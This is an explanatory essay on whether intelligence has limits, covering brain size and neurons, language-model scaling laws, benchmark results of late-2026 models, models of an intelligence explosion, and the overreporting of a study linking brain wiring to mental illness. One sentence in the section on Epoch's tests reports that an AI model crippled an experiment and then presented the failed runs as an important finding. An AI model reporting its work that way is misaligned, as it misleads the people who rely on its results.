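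These animals don't show that a brain can be too big, however, because within each group of mammals, larger brains still have more cortical neurons. By the formulas that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use, doubling the mass of the brain adds about 50 per cent more cortical neurons in whales and their hoofed relatives, and about 90 per cent more in primates. The number of neurons grows more slowly than the brain, but shows no sign of peaking. An elephant probably thinks less well than a human because it has a different kind of cortex, and a smaller elephant brain would presumably have even fewer cortical neurons.

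Neurons also aren't equally capable in every species. Neurons in the minke whale's cortex have fewer and shorter branches than those in a giraffe's, so each probably receives less information. The minke's neurons also contain a protein that may help cells produce heat. Paul Manger, who worked on the minke study, has argued that whales evolved large brains partly to keep their neurons warm in cold water. If he is right, brain size is an even less reliable measure of a whale's intelligence.

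### Where evolution stops

Brains can stop evolving to be larger for reasons that have little to do with thinking. Natural selection favours animals that leave more surviving offspring, so a brain that thinks better is no advantage if the animal starves or reproduces too slowly. Hofman notes that primates with larger brains mature later and reproduce more slowly. In diving animals, neurons also use up the oxygen carried for the dive. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, a comparison of ten species of whales and dolphins, suggests that this oxygen use may be why dolphins make shorter dives than the deep-diving toothed whales.

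Even if Cochrane and colleagues are right that the human brain is close to the best that neurons can do, evolution did not have to bring it that close. It would have stopped wherever the next gain in thinking no longer made up for the extra food and slower reproduction that came with it. That point could be well below the peak, particularly if the curve near the top is as flat as both models suggest.

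Human brains were once larger than they are now. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 millilitres for 29 braincases from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, and describes a significant reduction afterwards. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the fall over the past 10,000 years at about 10 per cent, during a period when culture and technology advanced enormously. We can't test the intelligence of Palaeolithic people, so we don't know whether they thought better or worse than we do. But brains of their size were clearly viable, and the later reduction makes it hard to argue that natural selection always favoured the largest useful size.

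Natural selection can also keep a design when a better one is possible. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Fox that the circuits for vision, smell and navigation have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals. This may be close to the best arrangement for neurons, as Fox suggests, or it may just be the one that happened to evolve and then kept improving. It is hard to tell which, because evolution can only modify brains that already work.

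Both models describe limits on nerve tissue, which don't transfer to electronics because a chip has no ion channels or skull. Besides the latency that holds back very large machines, some of the other trade-offs do have counterparts in electronics. Fox writes that a transistor about 10 nanometres across is so small that the presence or absence of a single boron atom can make it behave unpredictably. But engineers who reach such a limit can switch to a different material or a new kind of component, and their unfinished designs don't have to survive and reproduce.

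## Does more brain or more computing power keep adding intelligence?

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests, on average. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) analysed 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 from a large British health study who had a brain scan and at least one test result. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so they combined four tests into a single score for general intelligence. The correlation between intelligence and total brain volume in this sample was 0.276, according to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*.

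A correlation of 0 means that two measurements have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that anyone who knows one can work out the other exactly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes with variation in the other. Here that share is 7.6 per cent, so more than 92 per cent of the variation in scores has other causes. In a randomly chosen pair of these people, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 59 per cent of the time.

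Other estimates of the share range from about half to twice as much. The review and a genetic study, *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, give these figures:

| Evidence | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| External head measurements | 0.19 | 4% |
| 24 early scanning studies | 0.33 | 11% |
| 88 studies, with more than 8,000 people | 0.24 | 6% |
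| The same data, healthy adults only | 0.31 | 10% |
| Healthy adults who took better tests | 0.39 | 15% |
| UK Biobank | 0.276 | 8% |
| Another large study, of problem-solving only | 0.19 | 4% |

The early brain-scanning studies probably overstated the link between brain size and intelligence, because researchers publish strong correlations more often than weak ones. Poor intelligence tests, however, understate any real link, because errors in the scores lower the measured correlation.

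Men's brains are substantially larger than women's, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. The review suggests that other features of brain structure and wiring make up for the difference in size. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* found a significant correlation among women in every group studied, but none among men in two of the groups. Earlier studies had found no such difference between the sexes.

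De Garis proposed plotting IQ against features of the brain and extending the line. The line for brain volume is not very steep. The standard deviation of human brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average, and at a correlation of 0.276 between volume and IQ, each standard deviation goes with about 4 IQ points. A brain of twice the average size would be ten standard deviations above average, so the extended line predicts an IQ about 41 points above average. About one person in 350 already scores that high with a brain of ordinary size.

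Even this modest gain is speculative. Nobody in these studies had a brain near twice the average size, and a correlation doesn't show that extra tissue raises scores. Genes or good childhood nutrition could increase both brain size and scores.

### A trillion times more compute

Engineers routinely build larger AI models and measure the results, which nobody can do with human brains. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The average error over a large amount of text is called the loss.

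In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and training data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The last two terms are the reducible error, which shrinks as the model and its training text grow. *E* is the irreducible error, which remains no matter how large they get, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no reader can be sure of the next word when a story is about to name the winner of a raffle.

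The original fit was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots on a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early and that his paper had rounded the results too much. Their corrected version is

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

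A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Under that rule, the best way to spend extra compute is to enlarge the model and the training text by similar factors. The reducible error is then proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.178. A trillion times more compute would divide the reducible error by 10 to the power 12 × 0.178, or about 138. With the original exponents, it would be divided by about 72.

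The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built based on their findings. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The last column converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible error | Total loss | Equally likely tokens |
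|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 | 7.20 |
| A thousand | 0.046 | 1.863 | 6.44 |
| A million | 0.013 | 1.831 | 6.24 |
| A trillion | 0.001 | 1.818 | 6.16 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.817 | 6.15 |

Adding compute brings diminishing returns. Each halving of the reducible error takes about 49 times more compute than the last, and the trillionfold increase lowers the total loss by only 8 per cent.

No one could carry out the training run in the last finite row with current methods. It would need about 6 × 10³⁵ operations, roughly 30,000 times Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency wall for a three-month run. It would also need about 10¹⁸ tokens, far more text than people have written.

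The formula's predictions at that distance are also much less certain than their decimal places imply. Hoffmann's models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, so their training compute differed by a factor of at most about 23,000. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of *E* has a standard error of 0.03, many times the reducible error left after a trillionfold increase. Their estimate is also 0.12 higher than Hoffmann's, a difference almost as large as all of Chinchilla's reducible error.

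### How a small fall in error can bring a large gain

The irreducible error in predicting text measures how unpredictable the next token is to a reader who has made full use of everything before it, so it is not a limit on intelligence. To get its error down to that minimum, a model would have to predict the result of every calculation and the next step of every proof as well as the preceding text allows.

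Tokens that require such skill are rare, so they hardly affect the average loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 10 per cent. Raising that to 99 per cent would take the model from usually wrong to almost always right on these tokens, but would lower the average loss by only about 0.0023, roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of the total. Chinchilla's reducible error leaves room for nearly 70 improvements of this size.

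Small gains in reliability also multiply over a long task. A system that makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. If it cuts its mistakes to 0.1 per cent of steps, it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. Loss is not a rate of mistakes, so no one can calculate this gain in reliability from a scaling law. But both examples show why an 8 per cent fall in loss could come with a complete change in what a model can do, or with very little change if the model has mostly improved at predicting spelling and style.

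### Do the formulas still hold?

Recent work mostly supports Hoffmann's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, but gives less support to the exact formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that the advice still held. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, gives more reason to worry about extrapolation. Researchers choose different equations, training runs and fitting methods, and these choices can lead to significantly different conclusions. Many papers also omit details that others would need to check the results.

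The choice of equation can matter a great deal. *Skaling* (2026) compared a newer formula with Hoffmann's on models well beyond the range used for fitting. When both were fitted to a sparse selection of runs from one collection, the newer one's error was about a sixth as large, but the two did almost equally well when fitted to all the runs.

Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which usually follows training on text. The model attempts problems many times, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measured the results by giving models 1,000 problems that they had not trained on, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct attempts fitted an S-shaped curve better than the kind of formula that Hoffmann used:

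$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R* is the success rate after an amount of compute *C*. It starts near *R*₀ and levels off at *A*, and it is halfway between them when *C* equals *C*mid. *B* sets how steep the rise is. *A* and *B* here are different from the constants in Hoffmann's formula. If a model starts at 20 per cent and levels off at 60 per cent, with *B* equal to 1, it reaches 40 per cent at the midpoint, 56 per cent with ten times that much compute, and just below 60 per cent with a trillion times as much.

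This apparent ceiling applies to one model trained in one way on one kind of problem, and a developer could raise it by starting from a better model or changing the training method. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only after far more training than most developers can afford, so the ceiling is hard to see in practice. Over the range they reach, a simpler formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points fits about as well. That formula can't hold forever, because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent.

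Both formulas match the measured results almost perfectly, although only one of them has a plateau. Their forecasts are highly reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute, but less reliable for coding and planning. Because de Garis's scale is a trillionfold increase, a good fit over the measured range is no evidence about what happens there.

### What the models of late 2026 can do

Results on actual work are a better guide to ability than the loss. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that can use a computer and carry out many steps by themselves, on 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Professionals had already completed the projects, in a median of 11.5 hours and for a median of $200. The agents received the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether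 a reasonable client would accept their work as at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. Over those 13 months, the success rate rose about 17-fold and the odds of success about 27-fold, while the failure rate fell by two-fifths.

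Some of the rise came from changes outside the model. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the files against the instructions and sending them back for correction until it accepted them or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but it would still have scored 14.6 per cent if it had failed all the rest. So the index doesn't isolate the effect of more training compute, but it does show that using more compute on a project can improve the result if an agent can find its own mistakes.

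The gains in mathematics are larger still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's model has helped to solve long-open problems and scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level questions. That score leaves almost no room for the test to show further progress. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In 30 hours, it also put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

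Progress still depends on the kind of work. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Astra's lead came from a record score in mathematics, and it was three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 174, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as above the earlier trend for models of its type. But a more capable model adds little on tasks that a weaker one already does well. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Fable 5.2's improvement on the Remote Labor Index large and important, but says the model is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 on most everyday tasks.

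Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Both did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgment. For example, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

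The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index.

A score of 82 per cent may save much less than 82 per cent of the work, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Hong and colleagues argue that people hand a task over only when a model reliably does all of it well enough. They had already removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If so, years of steady improvement can have little economic effect until a final small gain makes a model reliable enough to be given the task.

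### Do returns fall off in the real world?

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, doubts that such gains will carry over to most important decisions. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he accepts that compute greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems, but argues that people, markets and ecosystems involve uncertainty that no amount of reasoning can remove. He cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that on many practical tasks even a highly capable AI may not do much better than human experts, because some of the uncertainty is irreducible.

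He uses crime as an example. Police records and economic data may show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system could predict who will commit which crime and when. Nobody has reliable data on the passing feelings and circumstances that matter, and more computing power would not supply that data.

Heylighen adds that recent models improved by absorbing knowledge that billions of people had built up over millennia. Now that they have absorbed most of it, further training on the same material should bring smaller gains. This fits Hoffmann's formula, in which enlarging a model without adding text can remove only one of the two reducible terms. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit, because a model generates new experience by attempting problems. But it works best when a program can check the answers, which is rarely possible for decisions about people or markets.

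He also argues that there are too many possibilities to check. No computer can check every possible chess game, and a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Real situations don't even have a fixed list of options. This rules out a machine that always finds the best action, but it doesn't show that machines will stay near the human level. Chess programs beat every human player without checking every game, because they choose better lines to examine. Heylighen explains the success of language models similarly, saying that they learn from experience which continuations are worth considering.

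The argument from uncertainty is harder to answer. It shows, as Dominitz and Manski's poll did, that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a fixed set of information, but it doesn't show that human experts are close to that limit. On some tasks they may be, and on others they may miss most of what they could learn from the data.

Small advantages can matter too when decisions repeat. Someone who wins 53 per cent of even bets has barely any advantage on a single bet, but over 1,000 independent bets of the same size will come out ahead about 97 per cent of the time. An investor or an insurer makes many such decisions, so a machine only slightly better than the experts could be worth a great deal to them. A government deciding whether to go to war can't rely on averages like this.

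The 2026 results support part of Heylighen's case. As he would expect, the models made their most impressive progress in mathematics, and at Epoch they were weaker on tasks that required judgment. He also cites early indications that AI agents do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of compute. But these failures are poor evidence that extra intelligence brings little benefit. Epoch's employees can do the tasks that the models failed, so irreducible uncertainty can't explain the failures, and a more capable model would have room to improve.

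Heylighen mentions that AI has so far affected employment less than many people predicted. Diminishing returns could explain this, but so could Hong and colleagues' threshold, since an employer may gain little from work that is two-thirds right. If the threshold is the reason, employment could change quickly once models pass it.

The Remote Labor Index is the strongest evidence against Heylighen. Its projects include design and video work with no single correct answer, and success on them rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year. But the projects are more orderly than much of real life, because each came with complete instructions and a professional had already shown that it could be done. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires dealing with people, and work whose success takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Heylighen's argument about missing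 information is most plausible for these excluded kinds of work.

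## Could machines that improve themselves go on improving forever?

De Garis expected artilects to redesign themselves, and to do it faster as they became smarter. AI systems already do part of the work of designing their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote more than 80 per cent of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

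AI systems that do the research needed to build more capable AI systems might overcome the diminishing returns that scaling laws describe for a fixed method. If each generation found better methods, later gains might come as easily as earlier ones.

### The step that Good left open

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people could. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

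Good's argument shows that a better designer can build a better machine, but not how much better it will be or how long the work will take. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The intelligence explosion he described can happen only if the designers' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of their task.

Chalmers (2010) set out the argument in *The Singularity*. If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and every machine then builds a successor that is more intelligent by at least the same ratio, the machines will be far above the human level after enough generations. The crucial premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

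The thesis could eventually fail and still allow very large gains in intelligence. If intelligence can be measured on a scale where percentages are meaningful, a hundred successive gains of 10 per cent would multiply it nearly 14,000 times, and 290 would multiply it about a trillion times.

### What could stop the climb

People might already be near a limit in the space of possible minds. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, because it would be a coincidence if evolution had reached the limit only recently.

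A second possibility is that better minds could exist, but people might not be clever enough to build a machine that can improve on itself. Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that doing a task well is different from being able to get better at it. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself. Yampolskiy replied that a machine superior to people in every field would also be superior at AI research, though he thought this objection was probably Walsh's strongest.

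Walsh's example is out of date, since today's models write the code for their successors. But they can't yet do the whole job. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Progress might also end at a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist. A hiker in fog who always walks uphill can similarly get stuck on top of the nearest hill. Chalmers replies that minds can differ in enormously many ways, so there are many ways to improve them. Designers can also switch to a very different design if they have reason to think it is better.

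Among obstacles of this kind, Chalmers worries most about diminishing returns. A gain of 10 per cent might lead to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Improvement would never stop, but the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. Walsh gives a similar example in which a machine improves forever without doubling its intelligence.

Yampolskiy points out that the total of some shrinking gains can grow past any limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes every number. But it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10⁴³ to pass 100, so gains like these would be of little use unless the rounds of improvement also became much quicker.

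Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. He compares Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This is a single case, and he chose it for its success. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion, including Chalmers's, rest on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

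### Which kinds of growth reach infinity

Ord starts from an equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

*A* is the AI system's ability on some measure, *dA*/*dt* is the speed at which it improves, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* sets how much present ability speeds up further progress. A system with twice the ability improves twice as fast if *r* is 1, and four times as fast if *r* is 2.

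| Exponent *r* | Growth of *A* | Each doubling takes | Infinite after, if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In a straight line | Twice as long as the last | Never |
| 0.5 | With the square of time | 1.4 times as long | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | The same time | Never |
| 1.5 | Faster than exponential | 0.7 times as long | 3.4 years |
| 2 | Faster than exponential | Half as long | 2 years |

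With any exponent above 1, even 1.001, *A* becomes infinite at a definite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. The equation would have to stop describing the real process before then, but it could hold while ability rose by many orders of magnitude.

In this equation, everything that grows faster than an exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this isn't true in general. His example is

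$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \log A$$

If *A* starts at 10, it reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but the doubling times shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. As in Yampolskiy's series, their sum grows past any limit, so *A* never becomes infinite.

Such growth could occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and they benefited slightly from one another's work, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of *A*. Duplicated effort could easily cancel this benefit. In a continuous equation, only a narrow range of formulas gives such growth. Many more formulas do once the model includes the time that each improvement takes.

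### The length of each round

An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work, so real self-improvement happens in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

Suppose a system's ability starts at 1, and each round adds the square of its current ability. It rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each round takes three months, ability passes 10⁵² after two years, but it remains finite after any number of rounds. The equation with *r* = 2 applies the same rule continuously, and its solution reaches infinity after three months.

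To become infinite in a finite time, the system must complete infinitely many rounds in that time, so the rounds must keep getting shorter. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose that computer speeds double with every two years of research, and that computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

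Ord proves that a self-improving system can reach infinite ability only if the lengths of all its rounds add up to a finite time and its gains add up to more than any limit. Yampolskiy's shrinking gains would reach infinity if the rounds shortened as in Solomonoff's example. A system that squared its ability every second would never reach infinity, however large its gains, because its rounds would not get shorter.

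Real rounds of improvement vary greatly in length. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips, months to improve the main stage of training, and seconds to adjust the software around a finished model. The quick adjustments change only a small part of the system, so the useful ones would probably soon run out.

Chan and colleagues say the longest current training runs last three months or more. Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving one trained model instead of starting again, or by finding more efficient ways to train. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

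### Where growth could level off

Ability may also run into a ceiling. Ord distinguishes six kinds, and only the first is a limit on intelligence itself.

| Source of the limit | Why growth might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and cannot forecast chaotic systems far ahead |
| Available resources | The solar system has only one star, and expansion to others would be slow |
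| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use compute much less well than some other method would |
| Training data | Much useful knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context, so the data lack it |
| The first system | Weaknesses in the system that starts the process may stop it before any other limit does |

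A machine might get past a limit on hardware or algorithms by inventing a new kind of either, much as Chalmers's designers leap away from a local maximum, but it could not get past a limit on intelligence itself this way. Two intelligence explosions that began with different systems might therefore level off at different levels of intelligence, and neither would have to produce a perfect reasoner.

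If generation times also have a minimum, Ord expects growth to go through several phases. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose every round improves a system by 10 per cent and takes three months when people do the research. As AI takes over, each round is 10 per cent shorter than the last, until a round takes one day.

While people do all the research, ability grows exponentially, by 46 per cent a year. Growth then becomes faster than exponential as the rounds shorten, and ability rises about sixtyfold in nearly two and a half years. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but far quicker, and a trillionfold gain takes about 290 days. Finally, ability levels off as the system approaches whichever ceiling is lowest.

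A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinity but not de Garis's trillions, though it could greatly delay them. If rounds never became shorter than three months, the trillionfold gain would take more than 70 years. Both figures assume that each round keeps adding 10 per cent, which is the point Good left open.

### Are the limits near or far?

In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but without runaway growth. He suggests that intelligence may have limits that emerge from its complexity, in addition to those set by physics. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to suppose that the limit on intelligence is close to the human level, or that it must be far above it.

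Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too far away to matter in practice, which fits Lloyd's figures for computation. If this is also true of intelligence, progress could look like an intelligence explosion even though it would eventually have to end. Yampolskiy calls this an open question.

Neither gives evidence of where a limit on intelligence lies, and several of Ord's ceilings could be much lower than the physical ones.

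Early growth gives little warning of a ceiling. A common equation for growth that levels off is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

where *K* is the height of the ceiling. When a system has reached 1 per cent of that height, it is growing only 1 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling at all. Measurements of AI progress are nowhere near precise enough to detect the difference.

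Researchers can estimate whether progress is likely to speed up in the near future by estimating the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research put into it doubles. If AI did all the research, progress would speed up if returns were above 1 and slow down if they were below 1.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for returns in three areas of AI research, but only one of the three uncertainty ranges lies entirely above 1. If returns stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. The estimates may be too high, because they come from years when compute was also growing rapidly, and compute may have caused some of the gains attributed to software. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after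 the main stage of training, which may make them too low.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that an intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency is the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of compute, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more and more tasks.

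Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. In 49 per cent of simulations that allowed for the uncertainty in the data, both were above 1. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

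These estimates can't settle the disagreement between Walsh and Yampolskiy. Tadepalli assumes returns stay the same however advanced AI becomes, so the equations contain no ceiling. Chan and colleagues accept that returns must eventually fall below 1 because of physical and computational limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then. Ord adds that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation.

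Records of many generations of AI systems would be more informative. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improvement, recommends tracking the gain from each generation, the time and resources it took, and whether the gain carried over to other fields. A large gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation quicker. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

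If returns fell steadily and new kinds of hardware and algorithms did not restore them, Walsh's doubts would look stronger. They would look stronger still if very different methods stopped improving at about the same level, since a limit specific to one method should not stop the others. If new methods repeatedly passed the point where old ones had stopped, the evidence would favour Yampolskiy. But no number of successes could prove that there is no limit, only that any limit is higher than the best system so far.

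## Do larger brains bring more mental illness?

The claim that large brains are prone to mental illness comes mainly from an experiment on mice and monkeys. In *Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout of the Cortical Network*, Horvát, Gămănuț and colleagues (2016) mapped connections in the mouse cortex and compared them with those of macaque monkeys. They studied no people and no animals with a mental disorder. Their evidence about wiring is good, but the link to mental illness was a guess that several news outlets reported as a finding.

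### Connections that thin out with distance

Horvát and colleagues traced nerve fibres by injecting a little dye into one area of a living mouse's cortex. The ends of the fibres there took up the dye and carried it back to the cells they had grown from. Four days later the team killed the mouse, flattened and sliced its cortex, and counted the cells that glowed under ultraviolet light. Each glowing cell had a fibre running directly to the injected spot, and the distance between the cell and the spot gave the fibre's approximate length. Thirteen injections labelled about two million cells. The team already had results from more than 6.4 million macaque cells.

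In both animals, the number of fibres falls exponentially with length:

$$p(d) \propto e^{-\lambda d}$$

Here *p*(*d*) is the relative number of fibres of length *d*, and λ (lambda) sets how quickly that number falls as length increases. The average length is 1/λ. Each time the length increases by that amount, the number of fibres drops to 37 per cent of what it was.

| | Mouse | Macaque |
|---|---|---|
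| λ, per millimetre | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Average fibre length | 1.3 mm | 5.3 mm |
| Average distance between areas | 4.5 mm | 26.4 mm |
| Distance divided by fibre length | 3.54 | 5.0 |
| Share of fibres that reach that far | 2.9% | 0.7% |

The average macaque fibre is about four times as long as the average mouse fibre, but the areas of the macaque's cortex are nearly six times as far apart. At the average distance between areas, a connection is therefore about four times as likely in the mouse as in the macaque (*e* to the power 5.0 − 3.54 is 4.3). The difference is larger between the most distant areas, where 50 to 80 per cent of pairs have some connection in the mouse, compared with about 10 per cent in the macaque.

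Horvát and colleagues tested how much of the wiring this rule explains by generating random networks that followed only the rule and the real distances between areas. These networks reproduced many features of the real ones, such as the number of two-way connections and the number of groups in which every area connects to every other. But the rule describes an average, and individual areas depart from it in consistent ways.

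Mice and macaques differ not only in brain size but also in that mice are rodents and macaques are primates. The mouse lemur helps to separate these two influences because it is a primate with a brain less than two centimetres long. In the one visual area that Horvát and colleagues compared across all three species, the lemur's connections thinned out at a rate between those of the mouse and the macaque. The researchers concluded that brain size and the difference between rodents and primates both matter.

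### How a speculation became a headline

At the end of their paper's discussion, Horvát and colleagues suggested that if long connections are weaker in the macaque than in the mouse, they may be weaker still in people. From this, they wrote, "one could speculate" that people are more susceptible to disconnection syndromes, which some researchers attribute to poor communication between brain areas. They gave Alzheimer disease and schizophrenia as proposed examples. They were bolder in the abstract, where they did not mention speculation and wrote that very weak long connections in humans would imply "an increased susceptibility."

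The day after publication, The Scientist reported that weaker connections could explain why larger brains are more susceptible to such disorders. This wording presented the explanation as tentative but the greater susceptibility as fact. Business Standard ran a news agency report with the same wording under the headline *Larger brains prone to mental disorders*. IBTimes UK had the most confident headline, *Why big brains are more likely to develop mental health disorders*, but its article quoted the speculation only in the last paragraph. ScienceAlert was more careful and warned readers about the number of "coulds".

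Some of the confusion came from the researchers' side. Stowe wrote in a University of Notre Dame news item, *Network physicist sheds light on Alzheimer's, schizophrenia*, that the results could now be extrapolated to the human brain. An interview with the team was titled *Human Brains, Because of Size, More Prone to Disconnection Syndromes*.

Horvát and colleagues gave no rate of illness for any species, so they did not show that species differ in susceptibility. Such a difference would be hard to establish for Alzheimer disease, which mostly affects old people. Mice rarely live longer than three years, so people could have a much higher rate of the disease simply because they live longer.

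### Are long connections in the human brain too weak?

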